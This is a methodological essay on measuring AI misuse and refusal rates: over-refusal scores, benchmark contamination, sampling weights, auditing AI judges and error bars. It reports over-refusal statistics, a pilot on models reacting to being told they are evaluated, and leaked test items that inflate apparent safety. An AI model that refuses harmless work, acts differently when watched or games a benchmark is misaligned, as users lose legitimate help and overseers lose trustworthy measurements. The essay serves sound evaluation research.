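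A different choice of harmless prompts could change d′ a lot. A model that refuses 81% of harmful requests has a d′ of about 2.4 if it refuses 7% of the harmless ones, and 1.4 if it refuses 30%. Differences of this size are realistic, given how much some models' over-refusal rates differed between OR-Bench and XSTest. Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that d′ depends on which requests a study uses and how difficult they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′, 4.08, but it and the two other leading commercial models received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost. When the researchers compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the d′ values changed, but the prompts still affected the criterion more than d′.

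Reporting the two refusal rates separately avoids hiding such differences in a single score. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) does this for Claude Opus 4.1. The share of harmful requests that received harmless responses rose from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, so failures fell by more than half. Refusals of harmless requests went from 0.05% to 0.08%, a change well within the margins of error. However, both models refused almost none of the harmless requests, which suggests that these were too easy to reveal a moderate increase in caution. Harmless requests that more closely resemble harmful ones would be a better check.

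### Anchor items that leak into training

Anchor items work only if their difficulty stays the same between editions of a test. Suppose an old model failed 20% of the anchors in a compliance test, and a new model fails 10% of the anchors and 20% of the new items. The designers would normally conclude that the new model is safer and that the new items are harder than the anchors, since the new model fails the new items twice as often.

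Both conclusions are wrong if the anchors leaked into the new model's training data and it learned to refuse those requests. The new model may be no safer than the old one, and the new items no harder than the anchors. In item response theory, with a discrimination of 1 for every item, the false gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new odds of passing to the old odds. The odds rise from 4 (80% to 20%) to 9 (90% to 10%), so the new model's level appears to rise by ln(9/4), or 0.81. The estimated difficulty of the new items is too high by the same amount.

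The error can persist even after the designers drop every anchor. Suppose a third model has never seen any of the items, is as safe as the old model, and fails 20% of the new items. The designers will credit it with the same false gain of 0.81 because they have recorded the new items as harder.

Designers can look for drift by comparing the anchors with one another. If a model does much better than expected on 10 of 100 anchors, those 10 may have leaked and the designers can remove them. This check fails when all the anchors leak together, because their relative difficulty stays the same. Designers then need a second, secret set. A model that fails 10% of the public anchors and 20% of equally difficult secret ones has probably seen the public set. Detecting that gap reliably takes about 200 items in each set, so designers with only a short list of secret anchors will detect only large leaks.

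Reynolds cites evidence that such leaks matter for other tests, from studies in which researchers built a new, unpublished version of a public test and found that the public scores had overstated performance. Keeping items secret has drawbacks, though, because outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and testing a model on a company's servers usually means sending the items to that company. Designers can limit both problems by rotating the anchors, retiring and publishing some with each edition and adding new secret ones. Consecutive editions still need enough items in common to link their scores.

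Changes in grading rules can also look like drift. Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round, and it reported an uplift of 1.53 for that model under Deloitte's updated grading rules. If Deloitte regraded the old plans, this keeps a change in the rules from being mistaken for a change in the models.

Testers don't need anchors if they can still run the old model on the new edition of the test. Anthropic replaced a small subset of its prompts between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and its addendum lists results for both models together. If both sets of results come from the updated prompts, the replacements can't create a false gain.

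### A fresh control for every item

The most thorough way to prevent a shared error is to give every item its own control. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* for SWE-bench Verified, the coding test in which OpenAI found many flawed checks. They tested whether models do better on its problems than on similar ones outside the test, as they might if they had memorised the answers. An earlier study had found such a gap, but its comparison problems came from other software projects, so differences between the projects could have caused the gap.

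The researchers chose 200 problems from the test and, for each one, looked for a similar bug fix from the same project to use as a control. The two fixes had to be no more than a year apart, and they could differ by at most one in the number of files changed and by at most 200 words in the length of their descriptions. The researchers used each control only once and chose the pairs before seeing any model's answers. They found controls for 199 of the 200 problems.

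They then gave two models the description of each bug and asked which files the fix had changed, allowing up to three guesses. They removed every pair in which either description named a changed file, since keeping only the other description would have unbalanced the comparison. This removed 98 pairs. They dropped one more because both halves concerned the same bug, which left 100.

| Model | Correct on the test's problems | Correct on matched controls | Gap in points (95% interval) |
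|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 (−3 to 23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 (−7 to 21) |

Both gaps are in the direction that memorisation would produce, but both intervals include zero. Yang and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Judging by the width of the first interval, a study would need roughly 350 usable pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. If it lost pairs at the same rate, it would have to start with about 700 matched pairs, more than the 500 problems in the whole test.

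Matching also did not rule out some alternative explanations. People had selected the problems in SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions, which could make them easier than their controls. The controls were also public, so the models may have been trained on both. The pairs left after screening had much shorter descriptions than the pairs the researchers removed, so the result may not apply to problems with longer descriptions.

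A second part of the audit asked the models to reproduce the actual fix, and an automatic scorer looked for exact matching lines. Human reviewers found five answers that reproduced part of a fix, but the scorer had caught only one of them. Yang and colleagues drew no conclusion from that part, because a comparison is unreliable if the scorer misses most of the reproduced fixes, even when the control is perfectly matched.

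The audit concerns coding, but the method could also apply to harmful requests. A tester could follow XSTest's example and write a new harmless counterpart for every harmful request in a set. For a request to make a pathogen more dangerous, the counterpart might be a vaccine researcher's question that uses the same vocabulary and level of detail. Two tests built this way would share no controls, so an unlucky or badly chosen prompt in one would not affect the other. If the same people wrote both sets, their blind spots could still cause the same systematic error in both tests.

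## How designers detect and correct bias from hard items

Designers who want to use hard items and still estimate the misuse rate in ordinary usage have to plan for it before choosing any items. The corrections depend on records, such as each item's chance of being selected, that nobody can reconstruct later.

### Sampling with known probabilities

The designer first describes a pool, such as a month of requests to a chatbot, and sorts it into kinds. They then draw items at random within each kind, taking a larger share of the kinds they want to study, and record every item's chance of selection. In the results, each item counts in inverse proportion to that chance. A failure on an item with one chance in 100 of selection stands for 100 failures in the pool. As a formula,

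estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where N is the number of requests in the pool, πᵢ is an item's chance of selection, and yᵢ is 1 if the model fails the item and 0 if it passes. The sum covers all the tested items. This method, inverse-probability weighting, undoes the over-representation of hard items.

The table applies it to the earlier example of ordinary, borderline and hard requests, with a pool of one million requests and 300 tested items of each kind.

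| Kind | Requests in pool | Each tested item stands for | Expected failures in test | Failures they represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 989,000 | 3,297 | 0.03 | 99 |
| Borderline | 10,000 | 33 | 3 | 100 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 3.3 | 60 | 200 |

The model would fail 63 of the 900 items, an unweighted rate of 7%. With weights, the expected estimate is 399 failures per million, which matches the true rate of 0.04%. That figure assumes an average of 0.03 failures among the 300 ordinary items, but a single test can only have a whole number of failures. In 97% of tests, the model passes every ordinary item, and the estimate is typically about 0.03%. In nearly all the others, it fails one ordinary item, which the weights count as 3,297 failures per million, and the estimate rises to about 0.36%.

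The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher than the estimate. A model that passes all 300 ordinary items could still fail on up to about 1% of ordinary requests, which is 25 times the example model's true overall rate. To bound the rate on ordinary requests at 0.01%, the designer needs about 30,000 ordinary items with no failures. The model in the example would usually miss that target, because its rate on ordinary requests is exactly 0.01%. It would fail about three of the 30,000 items, which supports a limit of only about 0.026%.

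Testing equal numbers of ordinary, borderline and hard requests also improves precision only slightly. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.057 percentage points, compared with 0.067 for 900 requests drawn at random from the whole pool. The most precise split of 900 would be about 790 ordinary, 80 borderline and 30 hard requests, whereas a hard set contains mostly hard ones. AI graders make much larger samples practical, as in OpenAI's resampling of past conversations, but the graders' own errors then limit the accuracy of the estimate.

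Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of selection. If a filter drops every request that a reference model refused, no weight can make the remaining requests represent the dropped ones. The designer can fix this by keeping a random one in 100 of the requests the filter would drop. Prompts that testers write by hand are harder to correct for because they aren't drawn from a pool.

The great advantage of random selection is that designers don't need a theory about which items are hard. *More with Less* (2026), a paper on survey sampling, notes that official statisticians value random selection partly because it protects them when a statistical model is wrong.

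### Choosing items while grading

Grading is often the most expensive part of a misuse test, especially if it takes a biologist to judge whether an answer would work. The designer can save some of this work by updating the chances of selection as grades come in. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed a way to do this without biasing the result. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts how badly the tested model will do on each ungraded item. The software picks the next item at random, with a higher chance for items where the surrogate expects a larger error. Someone grades it, and the software can then retrain the surrogate. The estimate is a weighted average of the errors:

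R = (1/M) × Σ vₘLₘ

vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

N is the number of items in the pool and M is the number graded. Lₘ is the error on the m-th graded item, and qₘ is the probability that the software would pick that item. If every remaining item was equally likely to be picked, the weight vₘ is 1. Early in a large pool, an item that was twice as likely to be picked as under equal chances counts about half as much. If someone grades the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the result is the plain average.

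In tests on image classifiers, the method needed only a quarter to a half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. Without the weights, it clearly overstated the classifiers' errors. When Kossen and colleagues selected items by one classifier's own uncertainty, they did worse than random sampling, probably because the classifier was too confident about its mistakes. The best surrogate for that classifier was a quite different kind of model. They also gave every item a minimum chance of selection so that no single item could get an enormous weight.

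For a misuse test, a designer could collect 10,000 answers, use an inexpensive classifier to predict which are harmful, and ask experts to grade a few hundred. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) adapts active testing to language models and points to the same weighted estimator.

The 2026 applications to misuse mostly select among possible answers to a single prompt rather than among test items. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that its reweighted estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that measuring a one-in-100,000 event directly may take about a million answers. Their method pauses partly written answers, continues more of those that seem likely to end in a failure, and adjusts the weights to keep the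 estimate unbiased. Testers can reuse the same answers if the definition of a failure changes. Both methods estimate the rate for one prompt more precisely, but the designer still has to choose and weight the prompts.

### Separating selection from measurement

Many designers will also want a score on the hard items alone. If the answers used to select the items also count towards that score, it will be biased by regression to the mean. Designers can avoid this by selecting items with one set of answers, discarding those answers, and scoring fresh ones. In the earlier example, where a reference model failed 100 of 1,000 items, this lowers its measured failure rate on the selected items from 100% to 16.4%. Fresh answers help only if the model's answers vary between runs. At the setting that makes answers most repeatable, the model will mostly repeat the failures that got the items selected.

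The reference model is still at a disadvantage, because the items target its particular weaknesses. The AFLite and Taiwan experiments both showed that a model does worse on items it helped to filter. Using several reference models spreads this disadvantage among them, and leaving out models from the same family as the model under test removes most of it.

If several companies' models are tested and each gets a set that leaves out its own family, the models face different items and their scores aren't comparable. With three companies, a designer could build one set from each company's failures and compare any two companies' models on the third company's set. This comparison is fair only if both models share about as many weaknesses with the third company's models, which may not be true if one company trained its model on another's outputs.

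A designer can check for this bias by selecting items with a different reference model, as Burnat and Davidson plan to do, and seeing whether the ranking changes. If the order of two models depends on which reference model was used to select the items, results on those items can't show that one is safer.

### Auditing passes as well as failures

Collecting new answers from the model doesn't remove defective items, because the model fails them every time. Removing them takes human review, and many designers would start with the failures because there are fewer of them. Reviewing only the failures can correct passes that were wrongly marked as failures, but it misses failures that were wrongly marked as passes. It can therefore only lower the harmful compliance rate, even if the original rate was already too low.

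Suppose an AI judge marks 50 of 1,000 answers as harmful, a rate of 5%. Ten of those 50 are harmless, but the judge missed 19 harmful answers among the other 950, so the true rate is 5.9%. Reviewers who check only the 50 flagged answers will remove the ten false alarms and report 4%, which is further from the truth than the original 5%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified similarly covered only problems that models often failed, so it was better suited to finding checks that reject working fixes than checks that accept broken ones.

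A two-sided audit includes all the failures and a random sample of the passes. The designer shuffles them and hides the judge's verdicts and the models' names, because a reviewer who knows that an answer counted as a failure may look for reasons to excuse it. At least two reviewers then judge each answer separately. The designer can correct the rate with

corrected rate = judge's rate + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict)

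where a harmful verdict is 1 and a harmless one is 0. The average has to represent all the answers, so each sampled pass needs a weight for the passes that nobody checked. In the example, the correction is (19 − 10)/1,000, which brings the rate to 5.9%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software with corrections of this general kind, and warns that evaluators commonly run statistics on raw judge scores.

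A small sample of passes gives a rough correction. If reviewers check 200 of the 950 passes and find four harmful answers, the best estimate is that all 950 include 19 harmful answers, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 48. The corrected rate could be from 4.5% to 8.8%, before counting any disagreement among the reviewers. When missed failures are rarer, the designer can use a classifier to flag suspicious passes and sample those at a higher rate, keeping each pass's probability of selection known.

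Full audits of this kind seem to be rare in misuse testing. Burnat and Davidson used part of the procedure in their pilot. Before the AI judge saw a request, they removed the words that described it as a safety evaluation or a live message, so the label couldn't affect the verdict. An AI model checked whether the paraphrases were equivalent in the pilot, but they plan to have three people do this without seeing the labels.

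### Reporting by difficulty and severity

A designer with sound items can still mislead readers by publishing one overall rate. A table showing the number of failures and items at each level of difficulty and severity lets readers apply their own weights. The difficulty levels should come from the results of models outside the comparison, since question writers are poor judges of which items are hard for models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, question writers' difficulty labels on a science test were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 models.

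Rating severity requires human judgment, and experts should assign the levels before they see any model's answers. Yu and colleagues suggest following established scales, such as those that rate software vulnerabilities or physical injuries. They also want designers to say whether the steps between levels are equal, because an average level of 3.5 means very little if level 4 is a thousand times worse than level 3.

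The designer should also keep a random subset of the original pool and report its results beside those for the selected items. In an invented example, each set has 500 items.

| Items | First model's failure rate | Second model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for difficulty | 20% | 10% |
| Random subset of the pool | 2% | 2% |

The comparison shows that selection multiplied the first model's rate by ten and the second's by five, and that the large improvement on the selected items did not visibly carry over to the pool. A small improvement is still possible, because each 2% represents only ten failures, and 500 items would not reliably show a fall from 2% to 1.5%. The random subset helps measure only the effect of selection. If the pool consists of harmful requests written by experts, the subset can't show how often such requests occur in actual use.

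Designers should also report whether failures are spread across many items or concentrated in a few. NIST describes a statistical method that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. One model might comply with each of 100 harmful requests 5% of the time, while another might comply with five of them every time and never with the rest. Both have a 5% failure rate, but an attacker who sends any one of the requests 20 times has a 64% chance of success against the first model.

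The first pattern appears in real models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

### Error bars for related items

The usual formula for a misuse rate's margin of error assumes that the items are independent. Misuse tests often break this assumption by using several versions of one request. The MLCommons safety benchmark, for example, has 43,090 prompts built from 725 sentence fragments. A model that refuses to discuss one fragment will probably refuse most of the prompts that contain it.

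Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE₀ is the usual standard error, n is the number of items, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two items, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If related items tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

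At a failure rate of 5%, the usual formula, which treats prompts as independent, gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points for the MLCommons set. If all the prompts from a fragment passed or failed together, the test would have only 725 independent items, and the standard error would be about 0.8 points. The true standard error is probably between these two values. On three ordinary benchmarks, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the usual one.

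Miller also recommends comparing two models item by item when they take the same test. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the measured difference. Collecting more answers to each item helps less than adding items. In Miller's example, with items spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, a second answer to each item cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

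Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups or few failures. A 2026 pilot by Burnat and Davidson applied them to harmful requests, with 840 answers per model but only 20 items. The pilot tested whether later training had changed how a model reacts to being told it is being evaluated. For refusals, the clustered formula gave p = 0.050, and a check that repeatedly resampled the items gave p = 0.062. For harmful answers, which were rarer, the same check gave p = 0.18. Burnat and Davidson therefore based their main conclusions on a simpler item-by-item comparison.

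The usual formula for standard error can fail badly when a test has few items. If a model passes all 300 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model's failure rate is exactly 0%, although the true rate could be as high as 1%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for clustered errors, says that most evaluation papers still report scores without error bars.

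None of these calculations corrects for selecting hard items. The misuse rate measured on 10,000 hard items can have a tiny standard error and still be hundreds of times higher than the rate in actual use.

### HiBayES and small groups of items

Reporting by difficulty and severity leaves some groups with very few items. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, deal with this by letting each group borrow information from the others. In its simplest form, the statistical model is

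yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

logit(pⱼ) = θⱼ

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

yⱼ is the number of failures among the nⱼ items in group j, and pⱼ is the group's underlying failure rate. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of failure. The groups' values θⱼ follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The software starts from a prior and estimates μ and σ from all the groups together. The fewer items a group has, the more its estimate moves from its own results towards the mean.

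Pulling each group's estimate toward the average steadies noisy estimates but can hide an unusually dangerous group. Suppose items are grouped by subject, most subjects have failure rates near 10%, with a spread of 5 points, and the model fails three of ten items on one subject. A simple version of the calculation lowers that subject's estimate from 30% to about 12%. If the model had failed 60 of 200 items, which is also 30%, the estimate would be about 24%. A designer who sees a high rate in a small group should therefore test more items before trusting the lower figure.

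Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and estimated its accuracy at 47% and 84%. Averaging over all the items gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. HiBayES put the overall accuracy midway between the two groups, at about 65%. This stops the number of items in each group from determining its weight, but equal weights don't reflect usage any better. In the three-kinds example, averaging the logits of the three failure rates gives an overall rate of about 0.6%, about 16 times the true 0.04%. To estimate the rate in usage, the designer has to multiply each kind's estimate by its share of requests and add the results.

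Critics of Bayesian methods object that priors are subjective, and Luettgau and colleagues reply that stating them openly lets others challenge them. In their example, the prior for the overall mean is centred on 50% accuracy, with most of its weight between 12% and 88%. That is reasonable for coding questions but would be badly wrong for failures that happen once in 10,000 requests. Simulating results from the prior before using any data, as they recommend, should reveal the problem. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious and reports the widest interval that a range of plausible priors would give.

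One of the framework's rules could mislead in a misuse test. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. But a model tested on very few items has a wide interval, which can easily contain another model's narrower one. If a new model's failure rate is somewhere between 2% and 40%, and an old model's is between 5% and 8%, the two would count as equivalent even though the new model's rate might be five times as high.

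HiBayES's published examples cover coding, reasoning and agent tasks, not misuse. Burnat and Davidson ran a related Bayesian model on harmful requests in 2026, but only as a secondary check, because 20 items are too few to estimate well how much items differ. *More with Less* warns more generally that if the assumed model is wrong, such estimates can be biased and their intervals too narrow. Random sampling of the items still protects better against selection bias, and HiBayES is most useful for analysing the groups afterwards.

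### Publishing the selection rules

Outsiders can check or reverse these corrections only if they know how the items were selected. Some academic teams publish an exact rule. JMedEthicBench, for example, kept a harmful question only if at least two of five models refused it, which is the opposite of how a hard set is filtered. OpenAI describes its Production Benchmarks more generally, warning readers not to treat the results as rates in actual usage but not giving enough detail for them to reweight the results. More broadly, Yu and colleagues found an explicit statement of the risks addressed in only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks.

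The case against publishing is strongest for the test items themselves. A list of requests that reliably get harmful answers would help attackers, and developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident, until the test was no longer valid. Designers who intend to publish may also avoid the most dangerous subjects, which is another form of selection. The MLCommons team left out specialist terms for this reason.

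Keeping the items secret solves most of this but prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels or a biased filter. Independent auditors can check for both under confidentiality. They need the whole pool, including the items the designer rejected, because the accepted items alone don't show what the filter removed. An auditor could then draw a fresh random subset, repeat the selection and compare the results. The public would still have to trust the auditor, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

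Publishing the selection rule without the items is a reasonable minimum. The designer can describe the pool, the number of items of each kind, the chances of selection, the reference models and how many answers each gave, and the results of any audit. An attacker learns little from a rule like JMedEthicBench's, which doesn't reveal the questions. Detailed results are more sensitive, since a table of failure rates by subject could reveal a model's weakest area. A designer can merge the most sensitive subjects in the public table and give the full version to auditors.

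If the rule for selecting items is published, a developer could also use it to collect similar hard cases and train on them. That would be harmless if the model became safer on the whole pool, which evaluators could check with a secret random subset. Fixing the rule in advance also helps. Burnat and Davidson propose choosing their 480 items, 120 from each of four kinds of request, before any model answers them, so that nobody can adjust the selection after seeing which models it favours.
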